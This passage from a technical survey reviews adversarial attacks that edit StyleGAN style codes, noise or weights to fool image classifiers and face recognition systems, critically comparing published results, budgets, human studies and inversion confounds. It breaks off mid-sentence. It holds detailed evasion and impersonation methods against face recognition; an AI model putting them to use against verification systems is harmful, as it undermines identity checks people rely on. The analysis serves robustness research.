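Poursaeed and colleagues attacked image classifiers through the first StyleGAN. They perturb the style values y, the noise variables η, or both, using only the sign of each gradient:

y ← y − ε_y · sign( ∇_y L(F(G(y, η)), t) )

η ← η − ε_η · sign( ∇_η L(F(G(y, η)), t) )

L is the classifier's loss for the class t that the attacker wants. Because of the sign, each step moves every style value by the same amount, which is 0.004 in the untargeted attacks. Ten steps can therefore shift a style value by at most 0.04. For these attacks, t is the class with the lowest score on the original image, which worked better than raising the classifier's loss.

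The method has no projection step, so only the small steps and early stopping keep the code near its starting point. It stops as soon as the classifier errs, usually after 2 to 10 steps for an untargeted attack and 3 to 15 for a targeted one. On a thousand pictures of categories in LSUN, a collection of scene and object photographs, the style attack took an average of 6.8 steps when untargeted and 9.1 when targeted. The noise attack took 3.7 steps when untargeted and 4.5 when targeted.

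A follow-up, *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), reports that accuracy fell from 88.9% to 0.0% on LSUN and from 95.7% to 0.0% for a classifier that labels faces as male or female. The attack continues until the classifier errs, so accuracy near zero is almost guaranteed. The step counts are more informative, as is a related experiment with a fixed number of steps. That experiment used a different generator, which draws a scene from a map of labelled regions, to attack a model that assigns a category to every pixel. After ten steps, the model's accuracy had fallen from 67.9% to 2.7%.

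To test whether people could still recognize the true category, Poursaeed and colleagues showed each of 4,800 attacked LSUN images to three paid workers. The majority answer was correct for 98.7% of the style-based images and 99.7% of the noise-based ones. Workers also judged 70.8% of the style-based and 74.3% of the noise-based images to be real photographs, compared with 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images, so the attack itself reduced realism only slightly.

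These results do not carry over to faces. The style attack sometimes adds or removes objects, but a bedroom with different furniture is still a bedroom. A face can change much less before it looks like a different person. The study did not ask people about faces, and the researchers note that some attacks on the male/female classifier made women's faces more masculine or removed a man's beard. In such cases the classifier may be responding to a real change in the picture, so one cannot count the attack as a success without human answers.

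### A certificate that does not apply

Poursaeed and colleagues also tested 800 of their images, all of cars and cats, on a classifier protected by randomized smoothing. This defence adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that most copies receive. It comes with a proof that the answer cannot change while the L2 distance from the original image stays below

R = (σ / 2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

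where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most frequent class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Accuracy was 63.1% on clean images, 37.8% on noise-based attacks and 21.7% on style-based ones.

The proof behind the certified defence still holds, although the paper describes the defence as broken. The noise strength was 0.5, so R is only about 1.16 even if 99% of the copies agree on a class. For a 224 × 224 image with values from 0 to 1, changing every colour value by one brightness level out of 255 gives a distance of 1.52. An edit that recolours a car lies far outside the certified region, so the proof does not cover it.

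Nearly all of this evidence comes from generated pictures, so it doesn't test the effect of inversion error. To attack a real photograph, Poursaeed and colleagues first search for styles and noise that minimize a perceptual distance to it, then attack as before. They show a few face photographs attacked this way but give no success rate for them. The 2021 paper samples codes directly, and Poursaeed and colleagues say that inverting a whole large dataset is computationally prohibitive.

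### Five attributes with separate limits

An attacker can protect identity better by allowing only changes that people recognize as harmless. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, in *Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2023), restrict the perturbation to five directions in W that correspond to pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. The directions come from InterFaceGAN, a method for finding such attributes in StyleGAN's codes. The perturbation of the code is then

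η = Vᵀ δ

where the five rows of V are the directions and δ holds just five numbers, one per attribute. This reduces a search over 512 dimensions to a search over five.

Equal steps along these directions do not change a face equally, so each attribute gets its own limit ε_i: 0.5 for pose, age and eyeglasses, 0.2 for gender and 0.8 for smile. The attributes share one allowance,

Σ_i ( δ_i / ε_i )² ≤ 1

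which describes an ellipsoid. An attacker who turns the head to its full limit has nothing left for the other attributes, while turning it halfway uses a quarter of the allowance. If a step leaves the ellipsoid, the attack moves to the nearest point inside:

δ_i* = δ_i / ( 1 + λ / ε_i² )

A simple numerical search finds the λ that puts the result exactly on the surface. Attributes with small limits shrink the most.

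Pérez and colleagues generated 100,000 faces, each with a different identity, and attacked 5,000 of them, taking ten steps from each of ten random starting points. An attack succeeded if the model matched the edited face to a different person. Robust accuracy was 84.9% for ArcFace, and 76.9% and 71.0% for two versions of FaceNet trained on different photographs. In most of the successful edits, changes to eyeglasses made up the largest share of the allowed perturbation. Changes to smile and gender made up the smallest.

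No photograph was inverted in this experiment, so the edit caused all the errors. The conditions also favour the model, because each identity has only one picture and the edited face is matched against the image it came from, whereas a real system compares two different photographs. But accuracy on the same 5,000 attacked faces fell from around 85% when the database held 5,000 identities to around 70% when it held a million.

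Pérez and colleagues set the limits by their own judgement after looking at many generated faces, without a study of other viewers. ArcFace's accuracy rose to 98.3% when they shrank the whole ellipsoid to a quarter of its original size, and dropped to 4.1% when they enlarged it to eight times that size. They warn that going beyond the original ellipsoid may change the person's identity.

They also ran FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. It fooled the models on every face, but within the ellipsoid it found only 3 successes against ArcFace. PGD had found about 755 (15.1% of 5,000), which shows that a weak search can make a model look far safer than it is.

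Randomized smoothing over the five attributes certified only a small share of faces across the whole ellipsoid. Pérez and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks would fool the models. This may be true, but it doesn't follow from the certificates, because they are lower bounds on robustness, and an uncertified face may still resist every attack.

### BoundStyle

In September 2026, Shapira and colleagues published BoundStyle, an attack on real photographs, together with the defence StyleAT. They use StyleGAN3 and invert each photograph with an encoder, then optimization, then pivotal tuning.

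The attack lowers the similarity between the edited face and another photograph of the same person, x_e:

L = sim( F(C(G(c + δ))), F(C(x_e)) )

F computes the embedding, sim is the match score, and C is the recognition system's cropping and alignment. Because the loss includes C, shifting or tilting the head does not help the attack if the alignment would undo the change.

BoundStyle starts from a random δ within the limit β and takes 30 steps, each time dividing the gradient by its largest coordinate. The step size α equals β, so the coordinate with the largest gradient moves by β each step. Since the other coordinates move too, the step is usually longer than β, and the projection returns δ to the surface of the ball of radius β. The length of the final edit is therefore nearly always β.

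Most of the drop in accuracy occurs in the early steps. For a ResNet model attacked at β = 3, robust accuracy was 51.2% after three steps, 39.5% after 30 and 38.8% after 50. Shapira and colleagues therefore saw little reason to go beyond 30 steps.

The evaluation covers 216 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) and 156 from VGG-Face, with the match threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.01. At β = 3, seven recognition models averaged about 46% robust accuracy on LFW and 37% on VGG-Face. Results for a single model and dataset are less certain because the samples are small. For example, ResNet's 39.5% on LFW has a 95% confidence interval from 32.9% to 46.2%.

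### When people stop recognizing the face

Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people to judge whether two photographs, one of which was sometimes edited, showed the same person. The participants saw pairs from both datasets mixed together. The table shows their answers alongside ResNet's robust accuracy. It includes DiffPrivate, a rival attack that edits photographs with a diffusion model and has its own scale of budgets.

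| Attack and budget | People who recognized the pair | ResNet, LFW | ResNet, VGG-Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | about 85% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| BoundStyle, β = 1 | 64.8% | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| BoundStyle, β = 1.5 | 57.3% | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| BoundStyle, β = 2 | 48.2% | 70.8% | 59.6% |
| BoundStyle, β = 3 | 33.2% | 39.5% | 34.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 2 | 69.8% | 98.6% | 67.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 3 | 67.2% | 93.5% | 51.0% |
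| DiffPrivate, 4 | 54.9% | 71.8% | 30.3% |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 54.5% | 41.7% | 22.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 47.0% | 33.8% | 17.4% |

BoundStyle fooled people more often than it fooled ResNet at every budget, on both datasets. People were also less accurate than ResNet on unedited pairs, so a fairer comparison is the share of original accuracy each kept. At β = 1, people kept about 76%, while ResNet kept about 90% over the two datasets together. At β = 3, both kept a little under 40%.

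Many of BoundStyle's successes at large budgets may therefore no longer show the same person in any useful sense. The participants were a convenience sample, and someone who knew the subject might do better. Shapira and colleagues present the largest budgets as stress tests rather than realistic attacks, but people's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points even at the smallest budget.

Part of that loss may come from the inversion. The participants' unedited pairs contained original photographs, and the paper reports neither human nor model accuracy on unedited reconstructions. The inversion may also account for part of ResNet's drop from 99.1% to 93.5% on LFW at β = 1. But the inversion error is the same at all budgets, so the further fall to 39.5% is mostly due to the larger edits.

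### How DiffPrivate compares

A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise step by step. *DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025) uses one to help people evade recognition in photographs they post online. The relevant version inverts a photograph into Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, and optimizes the photograph's latent code against a recognition model for up to 250 iterations. For their comparison, Shapira and colleagues capped the length of the perturbation at values from 1 to 6 and iterations at 70.

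At its largest budget, DiffPrivate is the stronger white-box attack. It reduced the seven models' average accuracy to about 35.5% on LFW and 16% on VGG-Face, compared with 46% and 37% for BoundStyle. The gap is wider at budgets that leave human accuracy about the same. Human accuracy was near 48% for both BoundStyle at β = 2 and DiffPrivate at a budget of 6, but ResNet recognized 70.8% of the LFW pairs under BoundStyle and 33.8% under DiffPrivate.

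The VGG-Face results need more caution. DiffPrivate's smallest budget left ResNet's accuracy on LFW unchanged at 99.1%, but cut it from 100% to 77.4% on VGG-Face. Such a small edit probably did not cause the whole drop. The diffusion model may reconstruct the VGG-Face photographs less well, or the pairs may lie closer to the match threshold. A reconstruction-only control would have distinguished between these explanations.

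BoundStyle's clearest advantage is speed. It took 8.3 seconds per image, while DiffPrivate took 79.1 on the same graphics card, about 9.5 times as long. But BoundStyle's time apparently excludes inverting the training photographs and tuning generators to them, which took about nine GPU-days for 52,269 pairs. That is about 15 seconds per pair, longer than the reported attack itself. The advantage would be smaller for a photograph that the attacker has not yet inverted, unless DiffPrivate's time also omits inversion.

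Shapira and colleagues also gave both attacks six seconds against ResNet on LFW. DiffPrivate left accuracy at 98.6%, while BoundStyle reduced it to 85.2%, 75.0% and 50.9% at β = 1.5, 2 and 3. DiffPrivate takes 79 seconds for 70 iterations, so it completes only about five in that time. BoundStyle's result is puzzling because six seconds supposedly allow about 30 steps, but 50.9% is close to what the earlier experiment gave after three to five steps, and well above the 39.5% after 30.

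### Transfer between recognition models

Edits computed on one model can be tested on the others. Shapira and colleagues summarize the result in a score,

T = average over i and j ≠ i of ( ASR_ij / ASR_ii )

where ASR_ij is the attack success rate on model j of edits computed on model i. A score of 1 means that the edits work as well on unfamiliar models as on the one they were made for. BoundStyle scored 0.76 on LFW and 0.86 on VGG-Face, and DiffPrivate scored 0.43 and 0.68. DiffPrivate's edits did especially badly across architectures. On LFW, the transformer model SwinT kept 49% accuracy when DiffPrivate attacked it directly, but 90 to 97% when the edits came from convolutional networks. Running DiffPrivate for fewer iterations did not improve its transfer.

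The score is a ratio, so it favours attacks with lower white-box success rates. Multiplying it by the average white-box success rate gives a rough estimate of the absolute success rate on an unfamiliar model. On LFW, about 41% of BoundStyle's edits and 28% of DiffPrivate's would succeed. On VGG-Face, BoundStyle no longer leads, with about 54% to DiffPrivate's 57%.

An edit should also transfer well if it makes the face look like a different person, because any competent recognition model should reject a face that people no longer recognize, whichever model the attacker used to compute the edit. Flaws in the reconstruction would transfer in the same way.

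Le and Carlsson found that DiffPrivate transferred much better, with success rates from 87% to 98% against three unseen models on CelebA-HQ. But their conditions were easier for the attacker. They did not cap the perturbation, and they checked candidate images against a second recognition model. They also set the threshold for one false match in a thousand, which makes evasion easier than the one in a hundred that Shapira and colleagues used.

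### Does DiffPrivate hide noise in its edits?

Shapira and colleagues conclude that DiffPrivate owes part of its success to imperceptible pixel noise. Their most direct test applies filters such as JPEG compression and blurring to the attacked images before recognition. These filters remove fine noise but leave age, pose and lighting unchanged, so an attack they weaken must have depended on the noise. The filters raised ResNet's accuracy by up to 31.5 percentage points against DiffPrivate, but by at most 6 against BoundStyle. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, raised ResNet's accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 against BoundStyle.

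Training experiments support the same conclusion. Adding pixel noise attacks to a model's adversarial training improved its accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, but changed its accuracy against BoundStyle by only about one point, up or down.

The researchers also broke down the difference between each photograph and its attacked version into spatial frequencies, where low frequencies correspond to broad changes and high ones to fine detail. More than 90% of the energy lay within a radius of about 15 around the zero frequency for BoundStyle and about 30 for DiffPrivate. This is weaker evidence than the filters provide, because it measures shares of the total, and a large change in lighting or face shape would make the share of any fine noise look small. The difference also includes each method's inversion error.

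Shapira and colleagues extracted the five main directions from BoundStyle's perturbations. The images that followed these directions most closely showed an older face, different lighting with an altered nose, a younger face with smoother skin, a turned head, and a slightly different facial width. The researchers chose these labels themselves after looking at a few images per direction. Two of the five directions change the nose or the width of the face, features that people use to tell others apart, which fits the steep fall in human recognition.

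Hidden noise would also explain why DiffPrivate fools ResNet more often than BoundStyle does when the two affect human viewers equally, because people overlook noise that still affects the model. Le and Carlsson's description supports this reading, since they designed this version to achieve "imperceptible adversarial perturbations" and wanted hidden features that do not match what the picture shows.

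In Le and Carlsson's filter tests on CelebA-HQ, however, DiffPrivate still evaded recognition in 92 to 98% of cases after any of six filters, including JPEG compression and blurring. Only DiffPure had a large effect, reducing the rate to 35%. The results may differ because the original attack does not cap the perturbation. An edit that pushes the match score far below the threshold can still succeed after a filter weakens it. There is therefore good evidence that pixel noise contributes to the success of the capped version that Shapira and colleagues tested, but how much it contributes to the original attack remains uncertain.

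## Choosing which style channels to change

A gradient attack on the whole code changes hundreds or thousands of numbers at once, and the attacker finds out only afterwards what the edit looks like. Shapira and colleagues, for example, had to label BoundStyle's main directions by eye. An attacker who changes only a few style channels can know in advance that the edit will grey the hair or add glasses. Suitable channels are hard to find among the 9,088 in a 1024-pixel StyleGAN2, because changing them has to affect the target model's output but not a human viewer's answer.

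### How specific the channels are

Wu and colleagues computed three scores for each code space. Disentanglement measures how closely each coordinate is tied to a single attribute. Completeness is high if each attribute depends on only one coordinate, and informativeness measures how accurately a code predicts the attributes.

Of the 40 attributes their classifiers could detect, they kept the 31 that were common enough in the generated faces to test. For each attribute, they used only the 2% of faces with the highest classifier scores and the 2% with the lowest, since the classifiers are least likely to be wrong about those. They then trained further models to predict the attributes from the codes and calculated the three scores from these models.

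| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| S | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| W+ (separate test) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| S (separate test) | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The separate test gave each layer a vector from a different random face. The resulting pictures looked less natural and left only 25 usable attributes, so this test's scores are not comparable with the others. S scores highest in both tests. Its high completeness is especially useful to an attacker because a few channels are usually enough to change an attribute.

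Classifier errors can distort the scores. Wu and colleagues noticed, for example, that their lipstick classifier could miss lipstick on a man. They therefore also compared edits by how much they changed the classifiers' scores, sizing each edit so that the score for the intended attribute changed by the same amount. For gender, grey hair and lipstick, changing a single style channel disturbed other attributes less than InterFaceGAN or GANSpace, which both change many style values together. It also caused a smaller change in the face's embedding from FaceNet, a face recognition network.

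A clean grey-hair edit hardly changes a face's FaceNet embedding. Photo editors want this stability, but it hinders an attacker trying to evade FaceNet, who needs to change the embedding. Single channels are therefore probably better suited to attacking attribute classifiers, such as age estimators, than face recognition.

### Finding channels by region or by example

To find channels that affect one part of the picture, Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 images and computed how strongly each cell of a 32 × 32 grid responds to each channel. A segmentation network marked regions such as the hair or the mouth. For a region M, the researchers kept as many of the most responsive cells as M contains, and computed

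overlap = |responsive cells ∩ M| / |M|²

Dividing by the square of the region's size favours small regions. If 12 of a mouth's 20 cells are among the responsive ones, the overlap is 12/20² = 0.03. If 160 of 200 hair cells are, the overlap is only 160/200² = 0.004, even though a larger share of the region is responsive. A channel counts as local if the same region has the highest overlap in most images and the next most frequent region has it at most half as often.

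On faces, 1,871 of the 6,048 convolution channels (30.9%) met this condition, compared with 15.3% for cars and 7.8% for bedrooms. No colour-output channel met it. About a third of the local face channels control clothes, which a face-recognition system mostly crops away. Local channels also don't always have an effect that people can name. Among the ten most local channels for each part of a portrait, the researchers judged between four and ten to be meaningful.

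*StyleFusion* (Kafri, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021) uses a measure from earlier work that needs no gradients. The measure is the share of a channel's squared activations that falls inside a region, from 0 to 1. An attacker could use either measure to restrict an edit to one part of the face, such as the hair.

For a particular attribute, Wu and colleagues start from pictures that show it. They express each style value s of an example as its distance from the average over generated images,

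δ_u = (s_u − μ_u) / σ_u

where μ_u is channel u's average and σ_u its standard deviation, the usual size of its variation. They then rank the channels by

θ_u = |mean of δ_u| / standard deviation of δ_u

taken over the examples. A channel ranks high if its value is unusual in the same way in all of them.

Using 1,000 examples per attribute, the researchers ranked the channels and inspected the top 30 by hand. For 16 of 26 attributes, they found at least one channel that controlled the attribute by itself, and for 14 of those 16, the top-ranked channel did so. Grey hair had one such channel and bangs had eight, each producing a different style of bangs. Twenty examples can be enough if the search covers only channels that are local to the relevant part of the face, in which case a working channel appears among the top five more than 92% of the time.

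None of the other ten attributes, including youth, chubbiness and high cheekbones, had a single channel that controlled it cleanly. Wrinkles, glasses and grey hair each have their own channel, so making a face look older requires changing several channels together.

Neither method considers the target model. A channel can reliably grey the hair without affecting the classifier that the attacker wants to fool.

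### Where S goes beyond W+

In W+, a convolution layer and the colour-output layer after it share one vector, so an attacker generally cannot change one layer's style without changing the other's at resolutions from 8 × 8 to 64 × 64. In S, the attacker can change them independently. From 128 × 128 upwards, the shared vector has at least as many dimensions as there are style values for it to set, so S adds little control.

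This extra freedom probably matters less than its size suggests. Wu and colleagues perturbed the colour-output channels with noise 15 times as large as their normal variation, and still changed only colours. The coarse layers mainly affected the centre of the object. The finest layers, where W+ already has enough numbers, had by far the strongest effect. If an edit is limited to a few standard deviations per channel, changes to the colour outputs between 8 × 8 and 64 × 64 may hardly be visible.

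Changing style values freely can also produce combinations absent from training. During training, all 9,088 values came from a single w through fixed affine maps, so they could vary in at most 512 independent directions. Changing one channel alone almost always gives a combination that no w could produce. In Wu and colleagues' examples, the picture often remains realistic anyway, but larger changes in many channels carry more risk.

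Limiting each channel to its usual range does not remove this risk. Suppose two channels normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. For changes of a and b standard deviations, a distance that takes the correlation into account is

d² = (a² + b² − 2 · 0.9 · a · b) / (1 − 0.9²)

Raising both channels by two standard deviations gives d = 2.1, an ordinary value. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount gives d = 8.9. This combination practically never occurs, even though each channel is within its range.

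Inverting a photograph directly into S causes the same problem. Wu and colleagues ran the optimization separately in W, W+ and S. Reconstructions were closest to the original in S and furthest from it in W, but edits worked best in W and worst in S, where they produced obvious artifacts. They got better results by training an encoder for S and then optimizing its output for 50 steps instead of a few thousand. An attacker can also invert into W or W+, compute the style values from that code, and then change channels.

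### Ranking channels by their effect on the target

With the target model's gradients, an attacker can look for channels that matter to the model as well as to the picture. Let m be the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model errs when m falls below zero. For small changes Δ_u in the style values,

m(s + Δ) ≈ m(s) + Σ_u (∂m/∂s_u) · Δ_u

The gradient alone is a poor guide because the channels have different scales. A channel may have a large gradient but normally vary by only a thousandth of a unit. Multiplying by the channel's standard deviation gives its effect over a normal-sized change:

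r_u = |∂m/∂s_u| · σ_u

The selection then takes four steps:

```
1.  run the target model on x_rec and compute the margin m
2.  compute r_u for every channel with one backward pass
3.  move the channels with the largest r_u so that m falls,
    each by at most k standard deviations
4.  generate the new image and run the target model on it
```

Take a toy example with invented numbers. The margin is 1.2, and three channels, A, B and C, have scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 per standard deviation. Each may move by two standard deviations. The linear estimate gives

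```
A:  2 × 0.5 = 1.0      margin 1.2 − 1.0 =  0.2
B:  2 × 0.3 = 0.6      margin 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4
```

Two channels are therefore enough, and moving B slightly more than 0.67 standard deviations closes the remaining gap. Without A, the other two channels could lower the margin by at most 0.8.

The fourth step is necessary because the estimate assumes that each channel has the same effect throughout the move and that channels act independently. StyleGAN2's demodulation alone breaks the second assumption, since raising one style value reduces the relative weight of the others in its layer. If the generated image still has a margin of 0.1, the attacker can add C, which should lower the margin by up to 0.2, or recompute the gradients at the new code.

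The starting margin has to come from the reconstruction, or the edit gets the credit for any drop that inversion caused.

### StylEx tries every channel

In *Explaining in Style*, Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021) measure each channel's effect by changing it and running the classifier again. Their system, StylEx, is meant to explain a classifier by showing which visible changes would alter its answer. Its search procedure, AttFind, works as follows for a class y:

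1. Take a set of images that the classifier assigns to some other class.
2. Change each style channel of each image by a fixed step, once up and once down, and record how much the score for y changes.
3. Average the changes over the images, and discard any channel that raises the score in both directions.
4. Keep the channel and direction with the largest average, and remove the images on which that change alone had a large effect.
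5. Repeat with the remaining images and channels.

On a generator with 9,088 channels, AttFind's first round requires 18,176 trial pictures per image. Ranking the channels by gradient needs only one backward pass, but AttFind measures the actual effect of a full-sized step.

For a single image, StylEx adds channels one at a time, each time choosing the one with the greatest effect given the changes already made, until the classifier's prediction flips. Lang and colleagues counted how often changing up to ten channels was enough to flip the prediction on 1,000 images per classifier. They compared channels selected by AttFind, StylEx's search method, with channels selected by Wu and colleagues' example-based method.

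| Classifier | Wu and colleagues' selection, standard StyleGAN2 | AttFind, standard StyleGAN2 | AttFind, StylEx generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Perceived age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Perceived gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |

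On faces, almost all of the improvement comes from testing channels on the target classifier. With the same ordinary generator, AttFind flipped the age classifier's decision on 93.0% of images, compared with 16.9% when channels were chosen by attribute. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten channels was rarely enough, but changing 40 flipped the decision on 94% of images.

The results in the last column come from a generator that Lang and colleagues trained for the particular classifier. This matters most when the classifier depends on fine details. A generator trained on retinal photographs without the classifier produced only healthy-looking eyes, so no channel could show the disease. The StylEx generator computes its style values partly from the classifier's output. Some channels may therefore encode that output almost directly, so the 100% for retinas is weak evidence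 of what an ordinary StyleGAN could achieve.

StylEx works on real photographs. It trains an encoder along with the generator, and one loss term penalizes differences between the classifier's outputs for a photograph and its reconstruction. This should keep inversion errors low, although the published flip rates do not include a rate for unedited reconstructions.

A flipped prediction is an adversarial success only if the correct label stays the same. Lang and colleagues found that the top channels for leaves and retinas match known signs of disease, so a classifier that calls a leaf sick after someone adds those signs is correct. The age classifier is a better example of a mistake. Wearing glasses doesn't change a person's age, but every participant in a user study used the word "glasses" to describe the effect of that classifier's most influential channel.

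### Directions described in words

An attacker can also move many channels together along directions with a known meaning. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) let the user name the attributes in words. Their system, ZOOM, uses CLIP, a network that embeds images and captions in the same space. Subtracting CLIP's embedding of "a face" from that of "a face with eyeglasses" gives a direction for glasses. A matrix from StyleCLIP, an earlier editing method, converts this direction into changes to the style channels, and ZOOM drops the channels that barely change.

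For N attributes with directions d_i, the edited image is

x̂ = G( s + Σ_i w_i · d_i / ‖d_i‖ )

ZOOM optimizes only the N weights w_i, using the target model's gradients, and keeps each between −ε and ε. Its loss has three parts. One pushes the target model towards a wrong prediction, another preserves the structure of the picture, and the last keeps CLIP's prediction for the tested attribute unchanged. For example, when the target model detects glasses, the last part stops ZOOM from adding or removing them.

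Luo and colleagues started with five attributes: bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and a pointy nose. Combinations of these flipped a perceived-age classifier's prediction on 62.0% of images. Adding beard, smile and lipstick raised the rate to 91.0%. More attributes do not always help when the number of search steps is fixed. For a big-lips classifier, adding lipstick lowered the rate from 96.3% to 94.1%. More steps bring diminishing returns. The age classifier's prediction flipped on 80.5% of images after 25 steps, 91.0% after 100 and 92.9% after 200.

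Stronger attacks also changed the images more. In another experiment on perceived age, ordinary gradient steps flipped 67.2% of images, with a structural similarity to the originals of 0.57 (1 means identical). Steps that used only the sign of the gradient flipped 50.2%, with a similarity of 0.81.

In a study with 34 participants, people agreed that the edit had left the correct answer unchanged in 91% to 94% of cases for faces and 88% to 90% for animals. Roughly one flip in ten may therefore reflect a real change in the correct answer. The big-lips rates need even more caution, because the classifier was right on only 74.4% of ordinary photographs and "big" has no clear boundary. Participants told edited faces from real photographs 62% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

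In these tests, ZOOM sampled style codes and generated both the original and the edited picture, so the edit caused every flip. The results don't show how well the directions would work on inverted photographs, which ZOOM didn't test and whose codes may lie outside the region it samples from.

The successor, UMO, does not use the word list. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) optimizes a single change Δs over all style channels for many images and adds the sum of the absolute values of Δs to the loss. This penalty pushes the changes in channels that contribute little towards zero, so the optimization selects the channels. However, the penalty uses raw style values, so it is larger for a normal-sized change in a channel that varies widely than in one that varies little. CLIP then matches the result to words. UMO can start from inverted photographs, but Wang and colleagues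 used synthetic images.

### Blending a real face towards an attribute

*StyleAdv* (Le and Carlsson, 2024) edits real photographs to attack face recognition. It inverts each photograph with e4e and changes the resulting W+ code of 18 × 512 numbers. It therefore moves the code along combined directions rather than changing single style channels, although some of the editing tools it uses were built on S. It offers three kinds of edit, as well as a residual attack that changes the detail lost in reconstruction.

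The unguided attack changes the code c by gradient descent on a loss with three parts:

L = λ_P · L_P + λ_SE · L_SE − λ_ID · L_ID

L_P is the LPIPS distance between the photograph and the edited image, L_SE is the squared change in the code, and L_ID is the distance between the embeddings of the two faces. Because L_ID enters the loss with a minus sign, reducing the loss pushes that distance up, while the other two terms limit changes to the image and the code.

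For the attribute-guided attack, an editing tool first produces a code c_tgt that shows the same face with, say, a beard. The attack then blends the two codes,

c′ = α ⊙ c + (1 − α) ⊙ c_tgt

where α has one entry per coordinate and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An entry of 1 keeps the original coordinate and an entry of 0 adopts the beard's. The attack optimizes α with the same loss. Rearranging the formula gives the perturbation

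δ = (1 − α) ⊙ (c_tgt − c)

so a coordinate that the beard leaves alone cannot change at all. The gradient with respect to an entry of α is

∂L/∂α_u = (c_u − c_tgt,u) · ∂L/∂c′_u

This resembles the channel score r_u, with the size of the attribute edit in place of the standard deviation. Coordinates move most if the recognition model is sensitive to them and the beard edit changes them a lot. Since every entry of α is free, the attack can use some parts of the beard edit and omit others, so the result may not look like a beard.

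The target-identity attack replaces L_ID with the distance to another person's embedding, with a plus sign, so the face moves towards that person. It can run with or without an attribute.

Le and Carlsson used one version of ArcFace to compute edits meant to make a face pass as a chosen person, then tested them on four other recognition models. The edits hid the original identity in 84% of cases for FaceNet, 95% for MobileFaceNet, 98% for CurricularFace and 100% for another version of ArcFace. They impersonated the chosen person much less often. Latent-code edits meant only to hide the identity escaped verification in 94% to 100% of cases on LFW, depending on the model, and in 93% to 96% on MS-Celeb-1M, a larger collection of celebrity photographs.

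Some of these successes may be due to the inversion rather than the style edits. StyleAdv stops once the victim model's distance between the face and the photograph exceeds a threshold, set between 0.36 and 0.43, and its published loop first checks this on the unedited reconstruction. If the reconstruction already exceeds the threshold, the loop ends after a single update of the code and the photograph counts as a success. If the paper uses cosine distance, this would happen for a reconstruction with an identity similarity of 0.50, the average that Alaluf and colleagues measured for e4e, but not for one with the 0.75 that Roich and colleagues measured. The paper doesn't report how often the loop stopped at the first check, which would have served as a reconstruction-only control.

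An identification test on LFW gives stronger evidence that the edit itself hides identity. The recognition models ranked 1,674 people by similarity to each edited face, and the right person ranked about 1,440th on average, compared with about 838th for a random order. Flaws in the copy might make someone hard to find, but they are unlikely to rank that person behind most strangers. But these ranks are hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, which give average distances of 0.44 to 0.71 between photographs and edited faces. If those are cosine distances, most edited faces should still be closer to the original person than to strangers.

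The image-quality results also seem to include considerable inversion error. Le and Carlsson report an LPIPS of 0.27 and a pixel error of 0.055 for latent edits. Alaluf and colleagues measured 0.20 and 0.052 for e4e inversions without any attack. The two studies used different photographs, but the similar pixel errors suggest that the edits added little to the changes already made by inversion.

StyleAdv's advantage over rival tools is less certain. The paper gives a pixel error of 0.446 for Fawkes, about eight times that of the latent edits. This corresponds to a typical error of 0.67 per colour value, which is a third of the full range even on a scale from −1 to 1, and anyone would notice it. Fawkes is designed to add changes too faint to see, so the two pixel errors are probably on different scales.

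The choice of attribute also affected the results. With one editing tool, adding beards or baldness moved faces farthest from their original identity, and changing expressions moved them least. With another, purple hair worked better than an angry or surprised look. Hair colour should matter little to a face recognition network, so the optimized edit probably changed more than the hair. Le and Carlsson acknowledge that unguided edits can noticeably alter facial features, but say that guidance keeps the person more recognizable. They support this with example pictures, which are weaker evidence than Shapira and colleagues' study, where viewers were asked to match BoundStyle's faces.

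## Attacks through generator weights and reconstruction residuals

An attacker can also keep the code that inversion found and change either the generator's weights or the detail that the reconstruction lost. Moving the code soon changes what a picture shows, because a code in W describes the whole picture with 512 numbers. The generator learned to use these numbers on photographs in which mantises are recognizable, so a step that lowers a classifier's score for "mantis" tends to make the insect look like something else. Details such as the mantis's eye or the lettering on an airship have less effect on what a viewer thinks the picture shows, but a code in W can rarely change one of them alone. The weights can store such details, which is how pivotal tuning gets a close copy from a rough code.

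### Tuning the weights until the classifier errs

*Assessing Neural Network Robustness via Adversarial Pivotal Tuning* (Christensen, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2022) adds a fooling term to pivotal tuning. The resulting method, APT, uses StyleGAN-XL at 256 × 256 pixels to attack ImageNet classifiers, starting from photographs that the target classifier classifies correctly.

The first step is ordinary inversion. In 1,000 iterations, the attack searches for a code w_p and noise grids n that minimize the LPIPS distance to the photograph plus the usual noise penalty. The second step holds both fixed and adjusts the weights θ* to minimize

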